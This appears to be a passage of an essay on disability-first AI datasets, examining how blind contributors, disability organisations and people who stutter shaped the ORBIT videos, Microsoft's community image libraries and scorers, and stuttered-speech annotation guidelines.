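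In the same tests, accuracy was only 27.20% on panning videos, against 46.32% on the others, mainly because the object was out of view for most of each sweep. Using the panning videos properly would have meant paying sighted people to mark the frames in which the object appeared, so the project dropped them from the second phase. The project later paid a company to draw boxes around the objects in the benchmark's clutter videos, but by then it had excluded the panning videos for consistency with the second phase. Sweeping a phone around a room is a natural way to look for something lost, so the exclusion may have removed a realistic test.

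Theodorou and colleagues' figures do not establish their claim that the simpler instructions reduced drop-out. In the second phase, 32 people downloaded the app and filmed nothing, compared with 21 in the first, and there is no second-phase count of those who gave up after reading the instructions. Stronger evidence is that most second-phase contributors finished their videos and filmed both kinds. The team had also asked them to film the clutter videos first, wherever they normally kept the object, so that nobody had to arrange a scene. It offered tutorials and live filming sessions too, though few people came to the sessions.

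Pay caused a more direct conflict. The first contributors seemed to be experienced users of accessibility apps who already understood why data mattered, so the researchers replaced the voucher with a donation to charity. Several people complained that they wanted to be paid for their work. In the next round, a charity handled recruitment and paid participants directly, but still fewer people took part than it had expected.

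### Names, filters and privacy

Participants had the clearest say over what to film. They often chose keys, wallets and white canes, but they also chose Braille readers, guide-dog harnesses, an insulin pen, a gauge that beeps when a cup is full, and dog waste. A sighted team could have guessed some of these, but probably not all of them.

The full release contains 4,733 videos of 588 objects from 97 people, slightly fewer people than the sum of the two phases' totals. For the benchmark, the standard test on which researchers compare models, the researchers removed 504 panning videos, 20 videos shorter than a second, and 387 videos of objects that lacked at least two clean videos and one clutter video. This left 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people. The other 20 people's videos remain only in the full release. Twelve of the 77 had supplied only one usable object each, so the researchers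 merged their videos with other people's to make artificial "users" with at least three objects. The benchmark therefore has 67 users, some of which combine several people's videos.

The researchers also used a program to group similar names. It turned the nouns in each name into numbers representing their meaning, and gave common nouns more weight to reduce the influence of typing errors and "collectors' idiosyncrasies". The team then corrected the groups by hand, ending with 132 for the full release. One group of medicines still includes an object whose owner had called it "money". The groups served mainly to summarise the collection, and the original names stayed in the data.

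A later project in India shows why it is worth keeping the names participants give their objects. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) describes 587 videos of 76 objects, filmed by 12 blind and low-vision people during 2023. One participant chose a *belan*, a rolling pin, because he wanted something "fully ours" that an ordinary app would take for a stick. The team kept that name, along with spellings such as "Trofi" and "Cain". They also left each video in the clean or clutter folder the participant had intended, even when a "clean" video showed several objects. But they matched the overall structure and file format to ORBIT's so that existing software could read the data, which meant participants could interpret the two categories for themselves but could not add another.

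Both teams overruled participants on privacy. ORBIT's researchers watched every video, deleted any that showed a name, a bystander or other identifying details, and asked for a replacement. A participant in India knowingly filmed two work trophies that bore his full name and his employer's address, because he was proud of them, and the team blurred those details. A strict rule is easy to defend when the data will be public and many contributors cannot check what the camera caught, but harder to defend as protection for somebody who knows what is in the picture and wants to show it. AccessShare, another system, described by India and colleagues, gives blind contributors automatic descriptions of their images, including possible private details, and lets them decide whether to share each one. The descriptions were sometimes wrong, but people valued having the choice.

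### What others did with the videos

The university released ORBIT in April 2021 under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the videos, even commercially, if they credit the source. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) used 1,069 clips from 51 of the participants for a different task, testing how well multimodal language models, which answer questions about images or video, could assist blind people.

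For one test, the researchers started from ORBIT's groups of names. A language model reduced each group to a keyword and wrote a question for it, such as what kind of assistive device was in the video, and the researchers reviewed the questions. The original task was to tell one person's belongings apart, whereas the new task was to identify an object's type, so groupings that the ORBIT team had used for convenience now helped determine the questions.

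For a second test, three of the researchers wrote 882 questions and answers about 98 clutter videos. Some questions were about the colour, number or location of objects, and others had no answer in the video, to test whether a model's response would indicate this. A participant who had filmed a set of keys therefore also supplied material for questions about the doormat and slipper beside them.

The results are useful to blind people. Seven models recognised general household objects with 52% to 70% accuracy, but assistive objects such as white canes and Braille displays with only 21% to 44%. The models were fairly small and openly available, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. The comparison was possible only because ORBIT's participants had filmed their assistive devices, so their choice of objects mattered even in a project they had not joined.

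They had no say in that project beyond their original consent. The consent form stated that their videos would become part of an open dataset, that the researchers might leave some out, and that participants could withdraw. Its wording, which Massiceti and colleagues reproduce, names no particular later use and offers no way to allow some uses and refuse others. The ORBIT team had anticipated reuse and listed question answering as a possible application. To help choose what to test, Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, who consented and were paid. For the existing datasets, they relied on the licences and describe no contact with the people who filmed the videos.

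Many participants might have been pleased with this use, and requiring 97 people's permission for every study would have prevented most studies. Less demanding options include telling contributors about new uses or having a panel of them approve commercial ones. Without such a measure, "disability-first" describes who the makers hoped would benefit first, and the licence does not enforce that order. Massiceti and colleagues mention robotics and self-driving cars as fields that could gain from few-shot learning, and a company in either field may use the videos without building anything for blind people.

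Withdrawing gives participants only limited control over their videos. They could delete videos in the app until collection ended, and they can still email the researchers to have their data removed from the university's server, but this does not delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

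## Disability organisations choosing images for image generators

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It learns from a huge number of captioned pictures, most of them from the web, and tends to repeat whatever those pictures have in common. Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* gives the example of generators adding pointed ears to people with dwarfism, because the web has so many pictures of mythical dwarves. For *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024) ran eight focus groups with 25 disabled people and found that generators repeatedly produced the same few stereotypes of each disability.

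Somebody must decide how a group should be shown before choosing pictures to improve an image generator, because the pictures will represent the whole group to strangers. The people who filmed their belongings for ORBIT, by contrast, needed names that told one person's things apart. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers tried to let three disability organisations decide how their communities should be shown. The organisations were Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa, which supports more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments in Kenyan schools and colleges; the Short Stature Society of Kenya, which has over 600 members; and Little People of America, which has over 7,500.

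Microsoft chose dwarfism and blindness and low vision as the two disabilities after two experts reviewed generated images for 662 prompts covering ten kinds of disability and found especially high rates of faults for these two. Each organisation then signed a contract that paid for its time and required it to take part in the research, build a library of 400 annotated images and release the library openly. One project lead from each organisation worked on this three days a week for three months. The leads chose and labelled images themselves and also acted as participation brokers. Unlike a broker employed by the developer, they worked for the community's own organisation, though Microsoft funded the work.

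### Starting from ten pictures

The work had three phases: defining good representation, building the library, and rating images that existing generators had made. The researchers wrote software for the project called the Community Library Creator, and added to it every week as they saw what the leads did.

The researchers tested questions about a community's values on their colleagues, but the answers were abstract, and it was unclear what a word like "independence" would look like in a picture. So they asked each lead to start by choosing at least ten pictures and explaining why each was good and what other people should understand from it. The lead from the blind organisation chose a picture of two girls in school uniform using digital Braille devices in front of shelves of bulky Braille books. He said it challenged the belief that educating blind children, especially girls, brings no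 benefit.

Each lead then arranged pictures into a magazine with a cover and five feature pages. The researchers added this step because testing a model requires well-defined concepts, which ten pictures with comments do not provide. The leads could add pages but found five enough. All three magazines had a feature on work, but the leads had different ideas of what it should show. The American lead wanted people with dwarfism doing ordinary jobs. The Kenyan short-stature lead wanted leaders, such as a politician, but also bartenders and tea pickers. The blind organisation's lead included a DJ and a photographer. A single label scheme for "disabled people at work" would have lost most of these differences.

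The researchers had decided to ask only about good representation, so that nobody had to spend months studying harmful images. The leads brought up stereotypes anyway, usually to explain which ones a picture countered. One exchange shows a difficulty with asking only about good representation. A picture led to a discussion of people staring at somebody with dwarfism, and the American lead was asked whether AI might help by portraying people as more integrated. She was open to that, but said she would still feel validated if some generated pictures showed the staring, because it was true to life.

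### Organisations as proxies for communities

Thieme and colleagues treat each organisation as a proxy for a community. An organisation has a defined membership and existing ways of consulting its members and settling arguments. It also limits how much variety an image library must show. Blind people in Kenya and blind people in the United States use different equipment and may want the world to see different things, so there would have been no obvious group to consult about a library for "blind people" in general. Working with organisations is better than using actors or employees as stand-ins, since members can complain to their own organisation afterwards.

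The leads organised the consultation themselves, and they went about it very differently.

| Organisation | People consulted about the themes | Groups missing | Change to the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa | 16 people at a full-day workshop | Rural members; younger children and students | High |
| Short Stature Society of Kenya | 57 people, in individual and group interviews | Elderly members | Medium |
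| Little People of America | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ sub-community; inclusion director; young adults' coordinator | Low |

The themes changed least where the lead consulted mainly people who already ran the organisation. Three cases are too few to show that this was the reason, and the American organisation's themes may have been right the first time. But a board is not a representative sample of 7,500 members, and it represents people with dwarfism who have never paid to join even less well.

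An organisation's purpose may also influence what its library contains. Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa exists to improve education through assistive technology, and its lead tested such technology as part of his job. Nearly all the pictures he chose for education showed a device in use. This could reflect what blind Kenyans most want others to see or what the organisation sees most often, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

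The sharpest disagreement arose at the blind people's organisation's workshop. The participants all lived in Nairobi, and some feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes. They also saw that leaving such pictures out would leave rural blind people unrepresented. The lead proposed asking rural members and holding a second workshop if the tension remained. When he travelled to rural areas, he was surprised to meet many blind farmers: "we assumed visually impaired people didn't farm, but quite the opposite". He added farming to the library. A list of categories fixed at the Nairobi workshop would have left it out, but the list was still open nine weeks into the project.

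### Why the library had to be balanced

In the second phase, the leads turned their magazines into libraries. The researchers specified a two-level structure. Themes had to cover every context that mattered to the community, each theme needed a similar number of sub-themes, and each sub-theme needed roughly the same number of pictures. The researchers settled on a total of 400 pictures (five themes of four sub-themes, with 20 pictures per sub-theme) to limit the leads' work.

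An image library needs a balance of subjects, whether it is used for training or testing. If a library of pictures of people with dwarfism has 200 of people playing sport and ten of people with their children, a generator trained on it will probably produce an athlete when somebody asks only for "a person with dwarfism". If engineers test a generator on prompts taken from all 210 pictures, and it does well on 90% of the sport prompts and 30% of the family prompts, its overall score is 87%, which hides the poor result on families. With equal numbers of each, the score would be 60%.

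Engineers can partly correct for imbalance afterwards. Averaging the two success rates in the example also gives 60%, without any new pictures. In training, they can show the model the rarer pictures more often. Neither method adds variety. Repeating ten family pictures 20 times still shows the model only ten families, and a success rate based on ten prompts moves by ten percentage points whenever one result changes.

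The project needed balanced libraries, but the case for 20 pictures per sub-theme is much weaker. The researchers drew only five prompts from each sub-theme for the rating phase. They trained no image generator on the libraries, so they had no measurements of how much an uneven library would harm the results. ORBIT's researchers, by contrast, had tested how much accuracy they lost by asking people for fewer videos.

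### Where the themes did not fit

The blind organisation's finished library had only seven pictures of work in the digital economy, 13 of farming and 13 of competitions or tournaments. Some of these gaps arose because the lead could find few photographs. A library of real photographs will have few or no pictures of things that few people have yet had the chance to do, or that nobody has photographed, though these may be the things a community hopes to see more of.

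Other gaps arose because some themes were broader than others. A handful of pictures can cover graduation, but work needed many more because it includes formal, informal and creative jobs in many settings. Giving both themes the same number of pictures would leave work less well covered.

The projects' requirements were hardest to reconcile with the diversity within each community. The Kenyan short-stature lead wanted to reflect 42 tribes with their own languages, dress and cultural objects, but a sub-theme of 20 pictures can't show each tribe even once. There are more than 400 types of dwarfism, so the American library would have been incomplete even if every picture had shown one person with a different type, and it would have had no room to vary anything else. The leads had to decide with other members how to divide the pictures between common and rare body types. *LPA-In-AI*, Little People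 of America's public description of its library, warns users that many experiences of dwarfism are missing from it.

The researchers relaxed several requirements. They did not enforce a minimum for sub-themes that were hard to fill, and when a sub-theme had too many pictures, they let leads split it or add another. The American organisation used three themes instead of five, with 23 to 46 pictures in each sub-theme. The researchers kept the total of about 400 pictures, the two-level structure and the general aim of balance. The leads still found it slow and mentally tiring to keep matching what they wanted to show to what the structure required.

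Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that the structure could pigeonhole communities, but they also found that it helped the leads see how much they had collected and when they would be finished. Both effects are plausible. Without a target, a lead might have collected pictures for a year or stopped at 50 portraits of friends.

The pictures varied with how each lead gathered them. Members who donated photographs mostly sent individual portraits, while trips to take new ones produced more group pictures. In a closing survey, all three leads rated their community's representation in the library four out of five. They said they would still add more children and elderly people, more families and groups, and rarer types of disability.

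### Explaining and marking each picture

The leads used the software to record why they had chosen each picture, whereas annotators are ordinarily told to describe what a picture shows. This required no technical knowledge, and the leads gave details that a stranger would have missed. One picture from Kenya shows a blind shopkeeper and a sighted assistant putting products on shelves. The lead explained that they arranged the stock systematically so that the shopkeeper could remember where everything was and run the shop with little help.

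OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned each explanation and picture into a prompt, which the lead could edit. The prompt for the shop kept the assistant and the shopkeeper's "entrepreneurship", but replaced the point about memory with a phrase about organisational skills for managing inventory. The loss is small, and the original reason might not have affected the generated image anyway. But the change shows how a second model's phrasing can enter data that a community has written, especially when somebody has 400 prompts to check.

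The leads also drew bounding boxes, which are labelled rectangles around parts of a picture. The researchers first asked them to mark whatever was important to their community, but the leads couldn't tell what would be relevant for AI. They boxed ordinary things such as a wall clock and were inconsistent from one picture to the next. The researchers then restricted the boxes to objects specific to the community and important people or animals, and allowed at most five per picture.

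The limit of five boxes gave participants more influence, which is unusual for a tighter rule. A lead had to choose what mattered, and the boxes became more relevant. The boxes and labels were still uneven. A lead might box a footstool in one picture and overlook it in another, or label a white cane without mentioning that it was folded.

The American lead created her own template, recording each person's age, gender, culture or race, type of dwarfism and activity. She wanted consistency, as an engineer would, but she was also accountable to members. People who donated photographs had asked what language the project would use about them and whether the researchers would choose it. She could tell them that she was choosing it on the community's behalf.

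### Rating generated images

In the third phase, the researchers fed 100 prompts from each library to three generators, producing about 300 images per community. The lead rated each image from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and could add a comment.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a follow-up on the same three communities by a team that again included Microsoft researchers, explains why the task used a single overall score. Developers often ask people which of two images is better, but the leads found many such comparisons impossible to make consistently. For example, one image might make an adult with dwarfism look like a child while the other removed the dwarfism altogether, and both were equally poor. The leads also struggled to score representation separately from image quality. Using a single score also kept the researchers from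 imposing their own list of what counts as good representation.

A single score doesn't record the reasons behind it. The Kenyan short-stature lead gave a "bad" to a picture of a student on a stepping stool at a blackboard. She thought the student looked like a child in uniform among students of average height. She also worried that the stool would be easy to fall off, and said the kind her community uses folds and has a second step. A model trained on the score is given only the rating, so any information about the problem with the stool has to come from other examples, if there are any.

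To protect the leads, the researchers had already removed images they considered clearly offensive, including those that showed blind people wearing blindfolds and those that did not show the disability at all. As a result, disability experts on the project decided which images were offensive and which were merely bad, and the leads could not choose whether to see what the generators were actually producing. Thieme and colleagues suggest that future projects should consider how much choice people have about engaging with negative material.

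### Predicting one lead's judgement

The follow-up used the ratings to train a Community Scorer for each organisation, a model that takes an image and its prompt and predicts the rating the lead would give. The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new images per community that the same leads had rated. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same images. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed.

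| Community | Community Scorer | Same model without the lead's ratings | LLaVAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| People with dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Training on the ratings clearly helped, since without them the model's rankings bore almost no relation to the leads'. The scorers also did better than LLaVAScore, an existing measure of how well an image matches its prompt, in all three communities, but none of these differences was statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The abstract's claim that the scorers align significantly better than other widely used metrics is therefore too strong for LLaVAScore.

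The scorers were useful but imperfect filters. They let through between 20% and 50% of the images the leads had rated bad, while the untrained version let through nearly everything. They also rejected between 10% and 31% of the good ones.

The lead from the blind organisation rated some of the images again six months later. His two sets of ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.54, weighted to penalise large differences more than small ones. Most of the changes were by one point, and several times he had lowered a score after noticing a mistake, such as a blindfold the filter had missed. The kappa between the scorer's ratings and his was only 0.24.

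Nobody in the three communities except the leads rated the images, so each of these figures measures how well a model predicts one person's ratings. *Measuring Preferred Representation* defends this choice by arguing that the leads had earned the authority to speak for others. For example, the blind organisation's lead visited schools in towns and the countryside after the Nairobi workshop, and consulted more than 50 people in all. This is far more preparation than most annotators get, and it resembles the discussion before labelling that Munir and colleagues recommend.

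The researchers did not compare the lead's ratings with other members', though they could easily have asked 20 members to rate 30 images each. Training a separate scorer for each organisation preserves differences between communities, but not within them. With a single rater there are no minority labels, and later users of the data can't find out whether rural or elderly members would have scored an image differently.

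### What the communities decided and what Microsoft had settled

The clearest gain for the organisations was control over language. The Kenyan lead preferred "people of short stature" and the American lead "people with dwarfism", and each library uses its own term. "We are very used to things being decided for us," the American lead said, and she called the chance to choose life-changing. The organisations did not have this control in the follow-up's test, for which the researchers wrote 40 new prompts and used the same set for both. Most of the prompts they list use "dwarfism", so the Kenyan lead rated pictures whose prompts used the other organisation's term. The researchers may have chosen it because not everyone who uses image generators will know an organisation's preferred term.

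The communities also set their own rules on consent. Members of the blind organisation discussed whether the owner of a photograph could consent for everybody in it. They agreed to leave out pictures that showed strangers and to ask the people they knew. For pictures of children, their lead sought consent through schools and guardians. The American lead instead asked adults with dwarfism to donate photographs from their own childhoods, though a generator trained on these may also reproduce some dated clothes and furniture.

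Before the leads arrived, Microsoft had also chosen the disabilities, the number of pictures, the focus on good representation and the use of ratings. The contract required open release, but Little People of America says its library is not open to the public. Microsoft may use it for this project, and anybody else must apply to the organisation's board. The board rules out uses in entertainment, surveillance and the marketing of medicines, among others, and permits no edited or derivative versions. Microsoft now describes the organisations as the owners of their libraries, who decide whether to share them and can remove a picture if somebody withdraws consent. It adds that making this possible took work on contracts and internal processes, so the company's usual legal practices had evidently limited participation too, before it changed them.

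Nearly all the evidence about how the leads experienced the project comes from Microsoft. Fourteen of the 17 people who wrote the 2026 paper worked there, and the other three worked for the partner organisations. Three of the research team had experience of disability. The leads gave their opinions in meetings with the people who were funding them, so their praise deserves some caution. The reports of failed boxes and half-empty sub-themes are easier to believe, because the researchers had no motive to invent them.

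A later library relies on a group instead of one lead per community. Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* describes people with upper and lower limb differences who choose and annotate images together and will then assess generated ones. Their first batch came out in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly*. This looks like an improvement because members of a group can disagree with each other. However, the organisation behind the library, Ottobock, makes prosthetic limbs, so it has a commercial interest in how often prostheses appear and how good they look. People who have chosen not to wear one may be poorly placed to object. Ottobock's chief experience officer told Microsoft that the community decides what counts as good representation and will continue to do so.

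This work has not yet shown that a library improves an image generator. Thieme and colleagues leave that to future work, and the follow-up trained models to judge images, not to make them. In late 2025, Microsoft changed how its products depict dwarfism, blindness, low vision and limb difference, according to Disability Scoop's *Microsoft Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025). The company said it had worked with disabled people and other experts to train its models, but the report does not mention the libraries, so it is unclear whether they contributed. The organisations can refuse a developer access to their pictures, but they cannot make a developer use them or stop the release of a generator that their leads have rated badly.

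## People who stutter writing rules for labelling speech

When people who stutter speak, speech recognition systems often interrupt them or get their words wrong. To improve these systems, engineers need recordings with labels that mark where stuttering occurs and what form it takes. The largest public collection in English is Apple's SEP-28k. It contains 28,177 three-second clips from public podcasts, many of which featured people who stutter talking to one another (Lea, Mitra and colleagues, 2021).

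At least three people listened to each clip and answered five yes-or-no questions about stuttering. They noted whether they heard a block (a pause or gasp when the speaker is stuck), a prolongation (a stretched sound, as in "mmmommy"), a repeated sound ("pr-pr-prepared"), a repeated word or phrase, or an interjection such as "um". These annotators had studied written definitions and sample clips, but they were not clinicians.

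The annotators agreed fairly well on repeated words, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, but poorly on blocks (0.25) and hardly better than chance on prolongations (0.11). Lea and colleagues reported these figures and warned that any results for blocks were speculative, because clinicians often need to see a speaker gasp for air to identify one. The dataset keeps each annotator's answers, so users have to decide how to combine them. Majority vote is a common choice, but Lea and colleagues trained their best model on the degree of agreement.

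### Labels that changed on a second hearing

In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025), two researchers who stutter, later used some of the clips to test Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The newer of the two versions they tested had a word error rate of about 23% on fluent clips and 42% on stuttered ones. For this test, Charan Sridhar had to listen to every clip and transcribe it. He thought many of the labels were wrong and changed them on 653 clips, about a quarter of the 2,621 in the final sample.

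Most of the mistakes he reported came from confusing ordinary hesitation with stuttering. Someone who says "ummmm" may be stuck or just thinking. To tell which, Sridhar listened for a strained voice or a change in breathing or tempo. By this standard, a short pause with a strained voice is a block, while a long, relaxed pause is fluent speech.

*Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) compared Sridhar's labels with the majority vote of the original annotators. If Sridhar was right, the majority vote wrongly marked 288 clips as containing a prolongation (false positives) and missed only 35 clips that did contain one (false negatives). The last column below combines these counts with Sridhar and Wu's totals for each label.

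| Label | Fleiss' kappa, original annotators | False positives | False negatives | Share of original labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolongation | 0.11 | 288 | 35 | 44% |
| Block | 0.25 | 251 | 67 | 43% |
| Repeated sound | 0.40 | 119 | 110 | 23% |
| Interjection | 0.57 | 193 | 85 | 24% |
| Repeated word or phrase | 0.62 | 88 | 55 | 18% |

When choosing the sample, Sridhar and Wu favoured clips in which all the annotators had heard the same kind of stuttering. The sample therefore had many positive labels, which gave checkers more chances to remove labels than to add them. This partly explains the direction of the errors, and it makes the percentages a poor guide to the error rate in the whole dataset.

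However, the same choice makes the changes more surprising, because many of the labels Sridhar checked had been unanimous. Lea and colleagues do not report whether any of their annotators stuttered, and Tang and colleagues assume that none did. If they are right, the annotators may have shared some mistakes, which a majority vote cannot correct.

The comparison is strong evidence that a person who stutters can hear the same clips very differently from the original annotators. It is weaker evidence about which label is right for any one clip, because Sridhar's labels are also judgements, made by one person who was not the speaker in the clips.

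### How the researchers and participants wrote the guidelines

Tang, Li and Wu work with AImpower.org, an organisation that develops speech technology for people who stutter. Of the three, only Wu stutters. The team had already recorded 51 English speakers who stutter and needed annotation guidelines for the recordings, so they took the disability-first principle that ORBIT's researchers had used for collecting data and applied it to labelling.

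*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech. Fewer than 20% reported any collaboration with people who stutter or with clinicians, and most of that collaboration was on preparing data.

Tang and colleagues began in March 2025 by reviewing clips where the two sets of labels differed. They also interviewed Sridhar and Rong Gong, a technology worker who stutters and had helped create a Mandarin dataset of stuttered speech. Sridhar thought the original annotators had followed "a rigid playbook" in which every "um" was an interjection and every pause was a block. He and Gong relied on subtler cues, such as breathing or the small sounds that teeth and vocal cords make when somebody is trying hard to speak. But Sridhar could not think of a way to quantify breathing. The three-second clips also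 made labelling harder, because "um" can sound like "I'm" without the rest of the sentence.

The researchers then drafted guidelines and took them to three online workshops in June and July. Sridhar attended all three and Gong attended one. At each workshop, people annotated a five-minute recording and compared their results. Two speech-language pathologists, clinicians who assess and treat speech disorders, then tried the revised guidelines on 15 minutes of speech and discussed for an hour where their annotations differed. One of them, Jia Bin, stutters, and the other, Julia Kerrigan, does not. Finally, four people who stutter reviewed annotations of their own recordings.

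### A repeated "how"

In one recording, the speaker seems to say "how" twice and stretch the "h" the second time. One annotation marked a repeated word, a prolongation and a block. Sridhar thought there was only a block.

He explained this by comparing the speaker to somebody trying to open a door. In a prolongation, the door is heavy and opens slowly while the person keeps pushing. In a block, it is jammed and the person has to bump into it repeatedly. On this reading, the speaker got stuck, went back and tried the word again, a technique called backtracking.

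The final guidelines have annotators make this distinction by listening for airflow, which is continuous in a prolongation but not in a block. They also count a repetition as a block if the speaker used it deliberately to get past a block. An outsider might never have thought of either rule. The airflow test seems usable, but the rule about purpose is harder to apply because annotators have to guess what the speaker intended.

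Tatianna Vassilopoulos, one of the four speakers who reviewed their own recordings, gave Sridhar's approach some support. She agreed that part of her recording sounded like repetition, but said this was how she sounded when she had a block. Her comment also suggests that a careful listener who does not know her could easily choose the wrong label.

People who stutter do not always hear the same thing, either. Sridhar noticed a light block in the middle of a repeated "s" in another recording. Wu listened again and still heard only the repetition.

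### Deciding what was worth labelling

Sridhar and Gong kept the draft's five labels, which came from Sep-28k, as a good balance between detail and usefulness. In the workshops, they compared these labels with other schemes, including that of FluencyBank, an archive of recordings for research on stuttering. FluencyBank separates a pause within a word from a block before a word, but both men experienced these as essentially the same thing. It also records the length of pauses, which could help engineers build systems that wait for a speaker to finish. Gong thought this information was valuable, but pointed out that software could calculate it from timestamps and block labels.

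They also chose not to label ordinary disfluencies, such as an "um" from somebody who is thinking. Annotators still write these down, but they label only the disfluencies caused by stuttering. The aim was to save work and concentrate on stuttered speech, but annotators still have to tell the two kinds of "um" apart, which is the hardest part of the job.

Gong judged how precise a label should be by what the model was for. When somebody repeats a sound very quickly, an annotator may have to replay the recording many times to count the repetitions. The count is unnecessary if the model only has to detect stuttering, but may matter if it has to transcribe speech. This is a more sensible way to decide how much effort to put into a label than a fixed target for kappa. But it requires knowing in advance how the data will be used, which is difficult with a public dataset, as the later uses of ORBIT's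 videos showed.

So participants weighed some of the project's instrumental needs themselves, which rarely happened in the projects that Cooper and Zafiroglu's brokers described. Sridhar and Gong were unusually well prepared for this, because both had worked with stuttered-speech datasets and probably already shared many of an engineer's priorities. Starting from a ready-made list may also have influenced them, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that existing frameworks affected everyone's views, including those of people who stutter. Adedotun Bello, one of the four speakers, later suggested a label for silence because a person can be stuck without making any sound, but the published guidelines still have five labels.

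The participants had more influence over what the labels meant. "Interjection" now covers only fillers that come from stuttering, including personal ones, such as a "you know" that somebody uses to cope with a stutter. An engineer could convert the new labels and train a model with the same five outputs as before, but the model would learn to recognise something different.

### One notation for two transcripts

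Toyin and colleagues surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists about the kind of transcript they wanted. The people who stutter generally, but not unanimously, preferred a cleaned transcript, which gives the intended words without the stuttering. The pathologists preferred a verbatim one, which they could use to assess a patient.

Tang and colleagues' four speakers wanted both cleaned and verbatim transcripts, depending on the situation. They preferred cleaned ones for voice commands and text messages. But Vassilopoulos remembered a job interview in which her stutter had been mistaken for a lack of competence, and wished she had an accurate record of the interview as evidence.

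The guidelines allow for both verbatim and cleaned transcripts with a single set of marks. Annotators put repetitions and stuttering-related fillers in square brackets, followed by a code for the type of event. Blocks and prolongations have a code but no brackets, since they add no words. Software can produce a verbatim transcript by removing the codes and brackets, or a cleaned one by also removing the text inside the brackets.

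| Annotation | Verbatim transcript | Cleaned transcript |
|---|---|---|
| `[pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare` | pr-pr-pr-prepare | prepare |
| `I [uh]/i work` | I uh work | I work |
| `My /bname` | My name | My name |

This notation lets users of the data choose either kind of transcript later, without anyone annotating the recording twice. It also makes the choice explicit. Toyin and colleagues found that very few papers on recognising stuttered speech clearly state which kind of transcript is the target, and they recommend that datasets include both kinds where possible.

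A block disappears from both plain transcripts, as the last row shows, so anyone who wants a record of it must keep the codes. The notation also leaves ordinary fillers outside the brackets, so the cleaned transcript drops an "um" that comes from stuttering but keeps one that comes from thinking. This is a small drawback of leaving ordinary fillers unlabelled, though software could remove them fairly easily.

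### Reviewing in sequence instead of voting

During the session with the clinicians, Wu proposed replacing majority vote with sequential review. One person would annotate a whole recording, then a second and a third would review the annotations in turn. The project could add reviewers with greater experience or knowledge. Bin and Kerrigan supported the idea, and both thought differences between annotators were not necessarily mistakes.

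Sequential review could prevent some of the problems in Sep-28k. Two fluent annotators can overrule one who stutters in a majority vote, whereas a later reviewer who stutters can correct them both. But the last reviewer has the final say, and the project decides who that is. Reviewers may also accept a plausible label too readily, as people do when they check a model's suggestions. And if each reviewer overwrites the previous one's work, the finished dataset won't show where they disagreed, as also happens with a majority vote. Bello suggested preserving disagreement with a combined code, such as `/b::/p` for a moment that could be either a block or a prolongation.

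Tang and colleagues did not compare sequential review with majority vote. The closest evidence comes from *Clinical Annotations for Automatic Stuttering Severity Assessment* (Valente, Marew and colleagues, 2025), in which three speech-language pathologists labelled videos from FluencyBank. For a smaller test set, they met online and discussed each disagreement until they resolved it. This took four hours for 102 disagreements in recordings of people reading aloud, and six hours for 303 in interviews.

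Valente and colleagues then compared the original labels with those that included the results of these discussions. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with both missed and false events. Majority vote scored 0.76 overall, while the individual clinicians scored 0.79, 0.76 and 0.67. On prolongations, majority vote scored 0.50, lower than any of the three clinicians. This may be because a vote discards anything that only one person noticed.

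The best clinician therefore did slightly better alone than the majority vote, which gives some support for letting a knowledgeable person make the final decision. But that clinician also took part in the discussions that settled the correct labels, and Valente and colleagues deliberately chose recordings with many disagreements. They were also testing discussion, in which everyone hears the others' reasons, and reviewers who work one after another may never hear them.

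AImpower.org already has two of the four speakers, Kerrigan and Benji Schussheim, review and refine the annotations for all four. Tang and colleagues call them data stewards and say that stewards should have the power to change annotations as people's understanding of stuttering develops. The role lets them keep making decisions about the labels, which participants in a single workshop could not do.

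### What the labels still miss

Some kinds of stuttering overlap. When Bin and Kerrigan annotated the word "from", Kerrigan marked a repeated "o" and Bin marked a prolongation, though Bin said she really heard a prolongation "infused with repetition". The final guidelines let annotators put several codes on one word. This works well when a speaker repeats a sound and then stretches it, but less well when both happen at once.

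Annotators can miss silent blocks because they worked from automatic transcripts, which divide a recording into segments around the audible words. An annotator who plays only those segments may never hear the silence where a block occurred. Kerrigan pointed this out, and the guidelines now include instructions to listen beyond the segments and examine the sound wave. Tang and colleagues also warn engineers against trimming these silences from training data, because the resulting systems can interrupt people during a block.

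Even an annotator who listens to the whole recording may not know why a speaker has gone quiet. In Valente and colleagues' test set, 202 of the 265 blocks came with a facial grimace, which an audio recording cannot capture. Bin and Kerrigan suggested using video during review. That would probably help, but speakers would have to give up more privacy.

The labels also miss some of what speakers feel. Bello and the fourth speaker, Amina Kobenova, noticed stuttering in their recordings that was missing from both versions of the annotations they saw. Kobenova was unsure whether to call one moment a block, because she normally gets stuck before a word and this time had already said part of it. Some people also swap words or insert an "uh" to avoid a block, and a listener may notice nothing unusual.

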